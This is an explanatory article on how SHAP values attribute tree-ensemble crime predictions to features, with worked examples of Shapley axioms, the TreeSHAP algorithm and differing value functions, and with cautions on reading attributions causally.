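# Using SHAP values to explain tree-ensemble crime predictions: what feature attributions can and cannot tell a policy reader

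## What does a crime prediction model predict, and why does it need explaining?

Crime prediction uses past data to estimate where crime will occur or who will commit it. Police have long used maps of past crime to decide where to patrol. Over the past two decades, researchers and some vendors have moved from these maps to machine-learning models that combine dozens of inputs. Many of the best-performing models are large sets of decision trees, and nobody can tell by reading one why it rates one street as riskier than the next. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) values are a common remedy. They split a prediction into one contribution per input, so an analyst can report, for instance, that last month's burglaries added four percentage points to a street's predicted risk. How a policy reader can use such a statement depends first on what the model predicts.

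### Places and people

In 2013 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, sorted predictive methods into four categories by what they try to identify: where and when crimes will occur, who will offend, who will become a victim, and who committed a crime that has already happened. According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026), two broad families emerged in practice, place-based and person-based prediction.

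Most SHAP studies of crime use place-based models, which divide a city into cells and time into periods, and predict whether a crime will occur in each cell and period, or how many will. The sizes of the cells and periods vary widely. In *From Data to Action*, Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana (2026) predicted five types of crime in Newark, New Jersey, for cells 1,000 feet wide. They used monthly periods because community organisations there plan by the month. In *Mapping the Risk Terrain for Crime Using Machine Learning*, Wheeler and Steenbeek (2020) made long-term forecasts of robbery in Dallas for 200-foot cells. A person-based model instead predicts whether each individual in a group, such as everyone leaving prison in a given year, will be arrested or convicted again within a set time.

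Both families predict recorded crime, meaning incidents that people reported to police or that officers discovered, and that police then entered in their data. Many victims never report, as the British policing centre NCVPP warns in its *Violence Against Women & Girls and Public Protection Strategic Threat Risk Assessment* (2026), and the Office for National Statistics uses a survey of victims as well as police records for its *Crime in England and Wales* (2026). Recording rules also affect the figures. In those covered by The National's *Robbery, harassment and fraud rise across England and Wales* (2026), robberies of businesses rose most, after police received new instructions on how to record theft and violence in shops. A model trained on those figures cannot separate the effect of the new instructions from a real rise. The American vendor SoundThinking says in its *ResourceRouter Crime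 Modelling Policy* (2021) that it aims to assess "future crime rather than future policing", so it leaves out most drug and nuisance offences, which officers tend to find where they patrol.

### What goes into the model

Each input to a model is a feature. The number of burglaries in a cell last month is one feature, and the distance from the cell to the nearest bus stop is another. A well-documented list comes from HunchLab, a forecasting program that the Philadelphia company Azavea built and that Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, tested with the city's police. Its features included:

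- crime counts over windows from the past 28 days to the past 364, and over the past 3, 7 and 14 days to catch the tendency of one crime to follow another nearby
- land use and buildings, such as zoning, schools, hospitals, bus stops and subway entrances
- census data, such as median income, rent, vacant homes and population density
- the distance to police stations and their density
- the day, the month and the police shift

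HunchLab could also use data on weather and sporting events, though the Philadelphia trial used neither. Azavea gave a practical reason in *HunchLab* (2014) for using more than crime counts. If patrols prevent crime in a cell, the cell's recent counts fall, and a model with no other features will then underestimate the risk there.

Newer studies also use data on people's movements. Kadar and Pletikosa, in *Mining large-scale human mobility data for long-term crime prediction*, built features from such data to predict yearly crime counts in New York's census tracts, arguing that census data record where people live but not where they spend the day. Studies have since added phone locations, taxi flows and satellite images of night-time lighting, according to *Safer cities with AI and algorithms* (2026), an account by the Italian research foundation FBK of a review in *Nature*.

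A vendor's description of its features is worth reading closely. *A Citizen's Guide to ResourceRouter* (SoundThinking, 2021) states that the product uses no demographic data, but the next page lists census data on "demographic characteristics such as population density".

### From one decision tree to five hundred

A decision tree is a short chain of yes-or-no tests that ends in a prediction. Take an invented set of 1,000 cell-months (one cell in one month), of which 50 had a burglary. That 5% share matches the one in the Newark training data. A tree with two splits might sort them like this:

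| Burglary in this cell in the past three months? | Three or more in neighbouring cells last month? | Cell-months | With a burglary | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (no second test) | 800 | 24 | 3% |
| Yes | No | 150 | 12 | 8% |
| Yes | Yes | 50 | 14 | 28% |

The training software tries many features and cut-off points and keeps the tests that best separate cells with a burglary from cells without one. The prediction at each end point, called a leaf, is the share of training cases there that had a burglary. The average prediction over all 1,000 cell-months is 5%, which is the baseline from which SHAP values measure departures. A different reference set, such as only the cells in the city centre, would have a different baseline.

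This tree is easy to read but crude, because it gives 800 quite different cell-months the same 3%. Boosting improves on it by adding more trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Suppose 200 of the 800 quiet cell-months are beside a railway station, and 14 of those had a burglary. That is a rate of 7%, so the first tree's prediction was on average four points too low for them. For the other 600, with 10 burglaries, it was a little over one point too high. A second tree can pick up this pattern with two tests, one for past burglaries and one for a station. The software usually adds only a fraction of each correction, perhaps a tenth, which would move the quiet station cells from 3% to 3.4%. A third tree is then fitted to the remaining errors. After several hundred rounds, the result is a model of gradient-boosted trees, and XGBoost is a widely used program for building one.

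The percentages above simplify one step. Boosted models for yes-or-no outcomes normally add up their trees' outputs in log-odds, then convert the total into a probability. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability that a burglary occurs divided by the probability that none does. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a 5% prediction to about 12.5% but a 50% prediction to about 73%, so the same contribution can change the predicted risk by very different amounts.

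A computer can print every test and leaf in 500 such trees, but an analyst could not easily tell from the printout how the model uses any one input. A cell lands in one leaf of each tree, and its score is the sum of 500 small numbers. Past burglaries may appear in 300 of the trees, with a cut-off of one burglary in some and four in others, paired with a railway station in one tree and with median rent in another. Even ten trees with three leaves each allow up to 59,049 combinations of leaves, and the trees used in practice are often larger. Upturn, an American non-profit that surveyed predictive policing products, put HunchLab's model at tens of thousands of decision rules.

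Size is only part of the difficulty. Even in the single tree above, a cell reaches the 28% leaf because of both its own past burglaries and its neighbours'. The prediction is 23 percentage points above the baseline, and the tree has no rule for dividing that difference between the two features. Dividing it requires a convention such as SHAP.

### Explaining a model afterwards, or building one that needs no explanation

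SHAP values are a post hoc explanation that an analyst computes after training, for a model too complex to read directly. Wheeler and Steenbeek illustrate the general form of such an explanation with their Dallas model, a random forest that averages 500 separately grown trees. In their example, the model predicts five crimes at a location. The distance to the nearest liquor store contributes 3.6 of them, the proportion of people in poverty 1.3, and everything else 0.1.

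The alternative is an interpretable model, one small or simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches a prediction. Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana judge interpretability by four criteria: the model has few parts, a person can reason through it, each part makes sense separately, and its features mean something to the people who will use it. They capped their simplest models at ten components, such as ten rules or ten coefficients. A central question in the dispute over SHAP in policing is whether such models predict crime about as well as boosted trees.

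Comparisons of this kind usually use AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At 0.7, if each pair has one cell with a robbery and one without, the cell with the robbery gets the higher score in seven pairs out of ten. Accuracy would be misleading here because most cells have no crime in most months. Only 4% of the cell-months in the Newark test data had a robbery, so a useless model that predicted no robbery anywhere would be right 96% of the time. AUC measures only ranking, so a model can have a high AUC even when its predicted percentages are all too high.

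### Boosted trees on patrol

HunchLab is the clearest documented case of police using boosted trees. Its developer, Azavea, trained a separate model for each type of crime, using cells 500 feet wide. Upturn reports that three years of hourly data for Lincoln, Nebraska, produced about 312 million combinations of cell and hour, from which Azavea drew a sample. Azavea chose the number of trees by checking predictions against data held back from training, because a model with too many trees fits random variation in the past data. A further statistical step converted the predicted probabilities into expected crime counts, and officers' maps showed the cells with the highest counts.

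Ratcliffe and colleagues could check the forecasts in five Philadelphia districts where police did not see them. In the property crime phase, the flagged cells and the cells touching them made up about 7% of the districts' area and contained about 14% of the crimes (68 of 489), twice what chance would give. This result probably understates the software's accuracy, because the trial required three flagged cells per district every day, even in quiet districts, and slightly shuffled which cells were chosen after officers in another city had complained of boredom. On about 40% of days, a district had no property crime during the shift.

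The features that drove these forecasts are now unknown. Azavea sold HunchLab to the gunshot-detection company ShotSpotter in 2018, and by the time the researchers wrote their article, the log files showing which variables mattered for each crime type were no longer available. In *Why We Sold HunchLab*, Azavea named the Chicago police as its biggest customer and called for vendors to disclose how their algorithms work. ShotSpotter, now called SoundThinking, sells HunchLab's successor, ResourceRouter. Its citizen's guide describes the model as machine learning but doesn't name the algorithm, so ResourceRouter may no longer use boosted trees.

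In 2026, place-based crime prediction is less fashionable than it was, but it is still spreading in some places, including Britain. Predictive policing was "all the rage" in the United States a few years ago, according to Police Chief Magazine's *Research in Brief*, and the R Street Institute now calls the results mixed. The UK government announced in August 2025 that it wants an AI-supported crime map of England and Wales by 2030. In April 2026 the Home Office said it would share maps of knife-crime hotspots, precise to 0.1 square kilometres, with 27 forces, according to Police Professional's *Forces to be given mapping technology to tackle knife crime hotspots* (2026). This technology locates concentrations of crime, which is a more modest task than forecasting. Since April 2024, West Midlands Police have used a model that forecasts youth knife crime over four weeks. By the force's own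 figures, it is on average 38% more accurate than a traditional hotspot approach. The College of Policing, the national professional body, lists the practice as "Untested" in *Knife crime prediction model* (2024), and the entry does not identify the algorithm.

### Three questions a policy reader may have

Suppose an official sees that a cell has a predicted burglary risk of 28% and asks why. The official could be asking any of three questions, and each needs different evidence.

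The official may want to know why the model produced this score. That is a question about software, and the answer lies in the model's trees and the cell's features, even if the model predicts poorly. SHAP values address this question.

Or the official may want to know what is associated with crime, such as which kinds of place have more burglary across the city or the country. A good predictive model contains information about this, but so do simpler statistics. *The predictors of police demand* (2026), a Home Office report, gathered 1,114 analyses from 62 British papers and found 49 predictors associated with crime and other demands on police. For instance, deprivation was associated with more burglary, and a larger prison population with less crime. The Home Office presents these as relationships and states that data alone cannot establish causation. Wheeler and Steenbeek similarly warn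 that the features highlighted for a high-risk cell on their Dallas map are not necessarily causes of its crime. Prediction does not require a view on causes. "We did not have any theory about what causes crime", a member of the winning team in a forecasting contest told the university's magazine in *Penn team takes top spot crime forecasting challenge*, and the team thought its method would probably also do well at predicting bee stings.

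Policy readers usually most need to know what would reduce crime, but the model's predictions are least useful for answering that question. The two features behind the 28% score are past burglaries in the cell and next to it, and no official can change how many burglaries happened last month. Finding out what works requires comparing places where someone acted with similar places where nobody did. Ratcliffe and colleagues made such a comparison in the Philadelphia trial, randomly assigning 20 police districts to different responses to the same software. Where a marked car patrolled the flagged areas, expected property crime fell by 31%, though the low counts in such small areas limited the trial's statistical power. Using unmarked cars or telling officers about the areas at roll-call brought no meaningful reduction.

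## How is a SHAP value calculated, and what does it measure?

The cell with a 28% burglary risk was 23 percentage points above the baseline, and the decision tree had no rule for dividing those points between the cell's own past burglaries and its neighbours'. SHAP divides them using a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing winnings. The economist Alvin Roth writes in *Introduction to the Shapley Value* that Shapley proposed, in a 1953 paper, representing the "value" of playing a game as a number.

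### Dividing winnings among players

In a cooperative game, players can form groups, and each possible group could earn a certain amount on its own. The problem is to divide what all the players earn together. One rule that seems fair is to pay each player the amount by which the total would fall without them, but these payments may not add up to the total. *The Shapley Value*, a set of teaching slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, describes a game in which all the players together earn 1 and any smaller group earns nothing. If any one player leaves, the total falls to zero, so the rule would pay every player 1 when there is only 1 to share.

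Under Shapley's rule, players join one at a time. A player's contribution is the rise in winnings when that player joins, and the Shapley value is the average contribution over all orders of joining. In the game above, only the last player to join adds anything. With three players, each comes last in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the winnings. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

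In symbols, the Shapley value of player i among n players is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is a group that does not include i, |S| is the number of players in it, and v(S) is what it could earn. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the players in which the members of S come first and i comes next. The second bracket is what i adds by joining S. The sum runs over every S, including the empty group. An exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. With three players, the share of orderings in which one particular player comes first and i second is 1! × 1! / 3!, or one in six.

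Averaging over orders may look arbitrary, but Shapley proved that no other rule meets a short list of requirements, or axioms. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, uses the names that are now standard:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
- Symmetry: two players who would add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Null player: a player who never adds anything gets nothing.
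- Additivity: if the same players play two games, each player's share of the combined winnings is the sum of their shares in the two games.

Shapley's original list had three axioms because one of them covered both efficiency and the null player, according to the *Shapley value* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. Laberge and Pequignot (2022), in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, explain the axioms in terms of employees and salaries. Under additivity, someone with jobs at two companies earns the sum of the two salaries, and their work at one does not affect their pay at the other. Additivity is especially useful for boosted trees, because an analyst can calculate SHAP values for each tree separately and add them up.

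### From winnings to predictions

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which treats features as players in a cooperative game and divides the gap between one prediction and the baseline among them. Instead of a group's earnings, SHAP uses a number for what the model predicts when only some of the features are known. The rule that supplies this number is called the value function.

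SHAP needs a value function because most models cannot run with an input missing. Lundberg and Lee describe an older method that trains a new model for every subset of the features. SHAP instead keeps the original trained model and averages its predictions over possible values of the missing features.

An invented model predicts a cell's yearly crimes from whether the cell had a recent burglary (R) and whether it has a late-night venue (B). It predicts 1 crime for a cell with neither, 2 for a cell with only a venue, 4 for a cell with only a recent burglary, and 9 for a cell with both. In this example, 40% of cells have neither, 10% have only a venue, 10% have only a recent burglary, and 40% have both. The baseline is therefore 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.6.

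Now consider a cell with both, which has a prediction of 9. Suppose the analyst knows only that it had a burglary. Half of the city's cells have a venue, so filling in B from the whole city gives the average of 9 and 4, which is 6.5. If the analyst knows only that the cell has a venue, filling in R gives the average of 9 and 2, which is 5.5. (Other ways of filling in the unknown feature give different values.) There are two orders in which the features can become known:

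| Order | R adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| R first, then B | 6.5 − 4.6 = 1.9 | 9 − 6.5 = 2.5 |
| B first, then R | 9 − 5.5 = 3.5 | 5.5 − 4.6 = 0.9 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 2.7 | 1.7 |

The two SHAP values sum to 4.4, which is exactly 9 minus 4.6.

Lundberg and Lee derived Shapley's formula from slightly different requirements, and the one they call consistency is the most useful in practice. If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are known, the feature's SHAP value cannot fall. Their proof that the formula is unique assumes a given value function, so it does not settle how to fill in unknown features. Critics also dispute whether axioms for sharing winnings justify trusting an explanation.

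### How TreeSHAP avoids checking every subset

With two features, the analyst needs the value function for four sets: neither feature, R alone, B alone and both. Each further feature doubles the number of sets, so a model with 30 features has more than a billion, and the analyst would have to evaluate them all for every cell. Methods that work on any type of model therefore sample some of the sets, which leaves random error in the results. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm called TreeSHAP that uses the structure of decision trees to compute exact SHAP values quickly.

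The tree behind the 28% cell had 1,000 training cases. Of these, 200 passed the first test, on a cell's own burglaries, and 50 of those 200 passed the second, on burglaries in neighbouring cells. The main version of TreeSHAP finds the value function by following the cell down the tree. It takes the cell's own branch when a test uses a known feature, but when the feature is unknown it takes both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way.

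If only the cell's own burglaries are known, the prediction is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 28 = 13%. If only the neighbours' burglaries are known, it is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 28 = 8%. The cell's own burglaries add 8 percentage points if they come first (from 5% to 13%) and 20 if they come second (from 8% to 28%), an average of 14. The neighbours' burglaries add 3 points if they come first and 15 if they come second, an average of 9. The two averages add up to 23 points, the difference between 5% and 28%.

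An older shortcut uses only the order in which the tree runs its tests. It would give 8 points to the cell's own burglaries and 15 to the neighbours', because the neighbours' test comes second. Lundberg and colleagues show that this shortcut gives too little credit to features near the top of a tree and can violate consistency.

The calculation above still goes through every subset. TreeSHAP gets the same result by working leaf by leaf:

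1. It goes down every branch once. For each feature on the way, it records two fractions. The "unknown" fraction is the share of training cases that took this branch. The "known" fraction is 1 if the cell itself would take the branch and 0 if not.
2. It keeps one running total for each size of subset, instead of one for each subset. This is enough because the weights in Shapley's formula depend only on how many features are already known. Ten features have 1,024 subsets but only 11 sizes.
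3. At each leaf, it takes one feature at a time out of those totals. The feature's share is the leaf's prediction, times the remaining total, times the known fraction minus the unknown fraction.
4. It adds up each feature's shares over all the leaves, and then over all the trees.

At the 28% leaf, for example, the fractions for the cell's own burglaries are 1 and 0.2. The neighbours' feature is already known in half of the orders, when the full weight reaches the leaf, and unknown in the other half, when a quarter of it does. The remaining total is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, and the share is 28 × 0.625 × 0.8 = 14 points. The full sum is:

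| Leaf | Cell's own burglaries | Neighbours' burglaries |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | +14.0 | +12.6 |
| 8% | +2.4 | −3.6 |
| 3% | −2.4 | 0 |
| Total | 14.0 | 9.0 |

The neighbours' feature gets no credit from the 3% leaf because no test on the path to it uses that feature, which makes the feature a null player at that leaf. Laberge and Pequignot prove that leaving out null players does not change the other features' shares. TreeSHAP can therefore skip most features at most leaves, and its running time depends more on the depth of the trees than on the number of features.

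The brute-force method takes O(TLM2^M) steps, where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in any tree and M the number of features. TreeSHAP takes O(TLD²) steps, where D is the greatest depth of any tree, because each leaf has at most D features above it and taking one out of the totals needs at most about D steps. For 500 trees with 16 leaves, a depth of 4 and 30 features, these formulas give about 258 trillion for the brute-force method and 128,000 for TreeSHAP. They leave out constant factors, so these figures are not running times, but the difference is large enough to determine whether the calculation is feasible. Lundberg and colleagues checked their code against the brute-force method on thousands of random models with fewer than 15 features.

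A second version of TreeSHAP fills in unknown features from a reference set, as in the example with R and B. It compares the cell with one reference cell at a time. If the reference cell has neither feature, the gap in predictions is 8, of which R gets 5 and B gets 3. If it has only a venue, R gets the whole gap of 7. If it has only a recent burglary, B gets the whole gap of 5. If it has both, there is no gap. Weighting these amounts by the shares of cells gives R 0.4 × 5 + 0.1 × 7 = 2.7 and B 0.4 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.7, as before. The running time is proportional to the number of reference cases, and Lundberg and colleagues used 200 in their experiments.

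Both versions calculate SHAP values exactly, so running either one twice on the same model and data gives the same numbers. The calculation is just as exact when the model predicts badly.

### How SHAP splits interactions

In the example, R alone raises the prediction by 1.9 from the baseline and B alone raises it by 0.9, for a total of 2.8, but together they raise it by 4.4. The extra 1.6 is an interaction between the two features, and Shapley's averaging splits it equally. R's SHAP value is therefore 1.9 plus 0.8, or 2.7, and B's is 0.9 plus 0.8, or 1.7.

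An ordinary SHAP value does not show this split, so a reader who sees 2.7 for the recent burglary cannot tell that 0.8 of it depends on the venue. Lundberg and colleagues therefore calculate SHAP interaction values as well, which give each feature's separate contribution and each pair's joint one. With many features, this produces a large table for every prediction, and the calculation takes longer, roughly in proportion to the number of features.

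Lundberg and colleagues also tested whether people would divide credit the same way. They asked 33 Americans to explain an invented "sickness score" by dividing it among fever, cough and headache. In one version, fever and cough each added 2 points, and having both added 6 more. The participants' consensus matched the Shapley values in all 12 scenarios. But only two features mattered in each scenario, so the result is weak evidence about how people would divide credit in a model with 500 trees.

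### What unit the values are in

A SHAP value has the same unit as the model output that the analyst chose to explain. In the example with R and B, the unit is crimes per year. For yes-or-no outcomes, the unit is usually harder to interpret. According to the SHAP library's documentation, the "raw" output of an XGBoost model for a yes-or-no outcome is in log-odds. A value of 0.5 on a chart of burglary risk may therefore mean 0.5 log-odds, not 0.5 or 50 percentage points.

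Log-odds contributions can't be converted into percentage points one at a time, because the effect of each depends on the risk it is added to. If the baseline is equivalent to a 5% risk and two features each have a SHAP value of 1, the first to be added appears to raise the risk by 7.5 percentage points and the second by 15.5. The baseline also depends on the scale. If half of the cells have a predicted risk of 1% and half have 9%, the average risk is 5%, but the average of their log-odds is equivalent to a risk of about 3%.

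The library can also calculate SHAP values for the probability itself. The values and the baseline then add up to the predicted probability, according to an older copy of the SHAP documentation. A statement such as "last month's burglaries added four percentage points" requires this setting.

### How to read the plots

Published studies rarely print SHAP values as tables. They use a few standard charts, and the example has few enough kinds of cell to show what would be in each one:

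| Cell | Share of cells | Prediction | SHAP value of R | SHAP value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 1 | −2.3 | −1.3 |
| Venue only | 10% | 2 | −3.3 | +0.7 |
| Recent burglary only | 10% | 4 | +1.7 | −2.3 |
| Both | 40% | 9 | +2.7 | +1.7 |

A force plot is a local explanation, meaning it explains a single prediction. Coloured bars on a horizontal scale lead from a marked baseline to the prediction. Usually red bars show features that raised the prediction and blue bars show features that lowered it, and each bar's length is the size of the SHAP value. For a cell with a recent burglary and no venue, a red bar of 1.7 and a blue bar of 2.3 take the prediction from the baseline of 4.6 down to 4. The missing venue has a bar because absence is also a value of the feature. The order of the bars has no meaning, since each SHAP value is already an average over all feature orders.

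A summary plot, or beeswarm plot, is a global explanation that shows many predictions on one chart. Each feature has a row, and each dot in the row is one case. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the feature's own value was high (red) or low (blue). In the row for R, the red dots would lie at 1.7 and 2.7 and the blue dots at −2.3 and −3.3, so a reader could see that recent burglaries go with higher predictions. The colours help less when a feature is a category, such as type of land use. *Explaining ML predictions with SHAP*, a tutorial that uses an XGBoost model of bank customers, shows such features in grey. The most important feature in its plot is how the bank contacted the customer, but a reader cannot tell from the plot which kind of contact raised the prediction.

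To find out, the tutorial uses a dependence plot, which shows one feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. Dots at different heights above the same feature value are a sign that the feature interacts with others. In the example, a recent burglary has a SHAP value of 2.7 in cells with a venue and 1.7 in cells without one. Lundberg and colleagues found a similar spread in a model of death rates, where a blood pressure reading of 180 raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones.

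The simplest chart ranks features by mean absolute SHAP value, the average size of a feature's values ignoring their signs. Otherwise, positive and negative values would cancel out. In the example, R's values average zero over the city, but their mean absolute value is 2.5. B's is 1.5, so R ranks first.

Ranking features by mean absolute SHAP value doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers predictions, and it combines the size of a feature's contributions with how common they are. A feature that adds 5 crimes to the prediction in 2% of cells and nothing elsewhere has a mean absolute value of 0.1, the same as a feature that moves every prediction by 0.1. The first could be a football stadium that matters a great deal to the streets around it, while the second could be of no practical interest. A summary plot would show the stadium as a few dots far to the right.

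### What a positive value means

A positive SHAP value means that the feature's current value raised this prediction relative to the baseline, not that more of the feature would raise it further. For example, a linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Lundberg and Lee show that if the features are independent, a feature's SHAP value in such a model is its weight times the difference between its value in this case and its average. Suppose a model predicts 0.5 fewer crimes for each additional street light, and the average cell has 10 lights. For a cell with 4 lights, the SHAP value is −0.5 × (4 − 10) = +3. The value is positive because the cell has few lights, and adding more would lower the prediction. For a cell with exactly 10 lights, the SHAP value is zero, even though the model gives street lights the same weight there as in every other cell.

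In more complex models, the sign of a SHAP value can also depend on the reference data. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (Vo, Chau and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model f = x₁ − x₂², applied to a person with x₁ = 16 and x₂ = 4. If x₂ is independent of x₁ in the reference data, its SHAP value is the average of x₂² in those data, minus 16. When x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5, the average is 13 and the SHAP value is −3. When x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the SHAP value is +12.

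Both cases use the same model and the same person. In both, the prediction changes at a rate (slope) of −8 as x₂ rises from 4. Raising x₂ to 5 would lower the prediction from 0 to −9, whichever reference data the analyst used. Someone who took the +12 as a reason to lower the score by reducing x₂ would raise it instead.

The size of a SHAP value can mislead in the same way as its sign. An official can rerun the model with B set to "no" to see what it would predict for the cell with both features if that cell had no venue. The prediction falls from 9 to 4, a drop of 5, but the SHAP value of B is only 1.7. It is smaller because it compares the cell with the whole city, where half of the cells already have a venue, and because R gets half of the credit for the interaction.

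## Why can the same model yield different SHAP values?

The cell with a recent burglary (R) and a late-night venue (B) had a prediction of 9 crimes a year, 4.4 above the baseline. SHAP attributed 2.7 of the 4.4 to R and 1.7 to B. It calculated this split by filling in the unknown feature with values from the whole city. An analyst who fills it in another way gets different SHAP values for the same cell, even with the same model and the same Shapley formula.

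### Three ways to fill in an unknown feature

Analysts of tree models have three main choices of value function, v(S), where S is the set of known features. The model is f, and x is the cell to explain.

- Interventional: v(S) is the average of f(x_S, z_rest) over all cases z in a reference set. The analyst takes each reference case, overwrites its known features with the cell's own values, runs the model and averages the predictions.
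- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The analyst averages the model's predictions only over cases whose known features match the cell's.
- Path-dependent: v(S) comes from the main version of TreeSHAP, which sends the cell down both branches at each test on an unknown feature, weighted by training counts, and adds up the results for all the trees.

The names vary between papers. Some papers use "marginal" for interventional and "observational" for conditional. Laberge and Pequignot call the path-dependent algorithm "Conditional TreeSHAP", which is confusing because the algorithm was only meant to estimate conditional values, and does so imperfectly, according to Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*.

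### One cell, four answers

In the invented city, 80% of the cells with a recent burglary have a venue, compared with 20% of the other cells. For a cell with a recent burglary, the conditional version uses the 80%, while the interventional version uses the citywide share, 50%, regardless of burglaries.

| Value function | Prediction if only R is known | Prediction if only B is known | SHAP value of R | SHAP value of B |
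|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.5 | 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.5 | (1.9 + 3.5) / 2 = 2.7 | (0.9 + 2.5) / 2 = 1.7 |
| Conditional | 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.0 | 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.6 | (3.4 + 1.4) / 2 = 2.4 | (3.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 2.0 |
| Path-dependent, tree tests R first | 8.0 | 5.5 | (3.4 + 3.5) / 2 = 3.45 | (0.9 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.95 |
| Path-dependent, tree tests B first | 6.5 | 7.6 | (1.9 + 1.4) / 2 = 1.65 | (3.0 + 2.5) / 2 = 2.75 |

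The first number in each bracket is what the feature adds to the baseline of 4.6 if it becomes known first, and the second is what it adds if it becomes known last. In the conditional row, for example, R adds 8.0 − 4.6 = 3.4 if it comes first and 9 − 7.6 = 1.4 if it comes last. It adds less when it comes last because a cell already known to have a venue probably had a burglary.

The last two rows describe two trees that make identical predictions for every cell. Both have four leaves, with values 1, 2, 4 and 9. In the tree that tests R first, only cells with a burglary reach the relevant test for B, and 80% of those have a venue, so knowing R alone gives 8.0, the conditional answer. If only B is known, the calculation gives equal weight to the two branches at the top of the tree and produces 5.5, the interventional answer. In the tree that tests B first, knowing B alone gives the conditional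 answer and knowing R alone gives the interventional one. The path-dependent version therefore takes one number from each of the other two versions, and the order of the tests determines which.

R's value is more than three times B's in one tree and well below B's in the other. If a model averaged the two trees, R would get 2.55 and B 1.85, halfway between the interventional and conditional values. A real model has hundreds of trees of different shapes, so its values are unlikely to fall halfway between the two.

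Filom and colleagues constructed two trees that make identical predictions, and chose the data so that the usual measures of a good first split are almost equal for both. Training software, which picks the better tree, could therefore have produced either one. The feature with the largest path-dependent value still differs between the trees for at least 27% of data points. More data would not solve the problem, they show, because path-dependent values do not in general approach interventional or conditional values. Interventional and conditional values are the same for both trees, because they depend only on the data and the model's predictions, not on how the tree is arranged.

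If the features are independent, all three versions give the same SHAP values. Here, the features would be independent if venues were equally common in cells with and without a recent burglary.

### Which version the software uses

According to SHAP's documentation, the library's current default setting, "auto", computes interventional values if the analyst supplies a reference set and path-dependent values otherwise. When Lundberg and colleagues introduced TreeExplainer, the library's tool for tree models, in 2019, it computed path-dependent values by default. The library later made "interventional" the default and added "auto" in version 0.47. Two studies that both used the default settings may therefore have used different value functions.

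XGBoost can also compute SHAP values without the SHAP library. According to its documentation, it now uses an algorithm called QuadratureTreeSHAP. The explanation library shapiq uses the same algorithm for its path-dependent mode, so XGBoost's built-in values are path-dependent too. According to an older XGBoost manual page, *predict.xgb.Booster.Rd*, the software weights cases by their Hessian, a quantity from training, instead of counting them equally. For a yes-or-no outcome, this weight is p(1 − p), where p is the case's predicted probability when the software builds the tree. A cell-month with a predicted probability of 50% then counts about five times as much as one at 5%.

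A reader who cannot see a study's code may be able to infer the mode from the units of its SHAP values. The SHAP library can convert an XGBoost model's log-odds into probabilities only in interventional mode. If a study explained an XGBoost model with this library and reports contributions in percentage points that add up to the predicted risk, its values are probably interventional. If its contributions are in log-odds, they could be from either mode. The units don't help with some random forests, whose raw output is already a probability. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of such methods that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and propose a ten-item checklist so that studies report the assumptions they made.

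### Credit for a feature the model never uses

The disagreement is easiest to see with a simpler model that predicts 9 crimes for any cell with a recent burglary and 1 for any other, regardless of venues. Half of the cells had a recent burglary, so the baseline is 5, and the prediction for the cell with both features is 4 above it.

In the interventional version, R gets all 4 points. Changing B never changes the prediction, so B gets zero. In the conditional version, knowing only that the cell has a venue makes a burglary likely, and the expected prediction rises to 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4. B therefore adds 2.4 if it becomes known first and nothing if it becomes known last, an average of 1.2. R gets the other 2.8. (The path-dependent version also gives B zero, because no tree has a test for it.)

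This is consistent with Shapley's null player axiom, under which a player who never adds anything gets nothing, though it can look like a violation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) explain in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the axiom applies to the game, not to the model, and in the conditional game B adds information about R. In their example, two features always have the same value and the model uses only one, yet the conditional version gives each half of the credit.

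Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi made the same point earlier in 2019. They proposed a stricter axiom, called Dummy, under which a feature gets zero if changing it never changes the model's output. Each game has only one set of Shapley values, but there are many ways to turn a model into a game, and each has its own Shapley values.

### True to the model or true to the data?

Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP with the conditional version. Because it is hard to compute, they approximated it by treating the features as independent, which amounts to using the interventional version. Janzing and colleagues argue that this approximation is the right method. They distinguish an object's real features from the numbers entered into a program. Those numbers cause the program's output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world. To find the effect of one input, an analyst should therefore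 set it and let the others vary as they usually do, without adjusting them to match.

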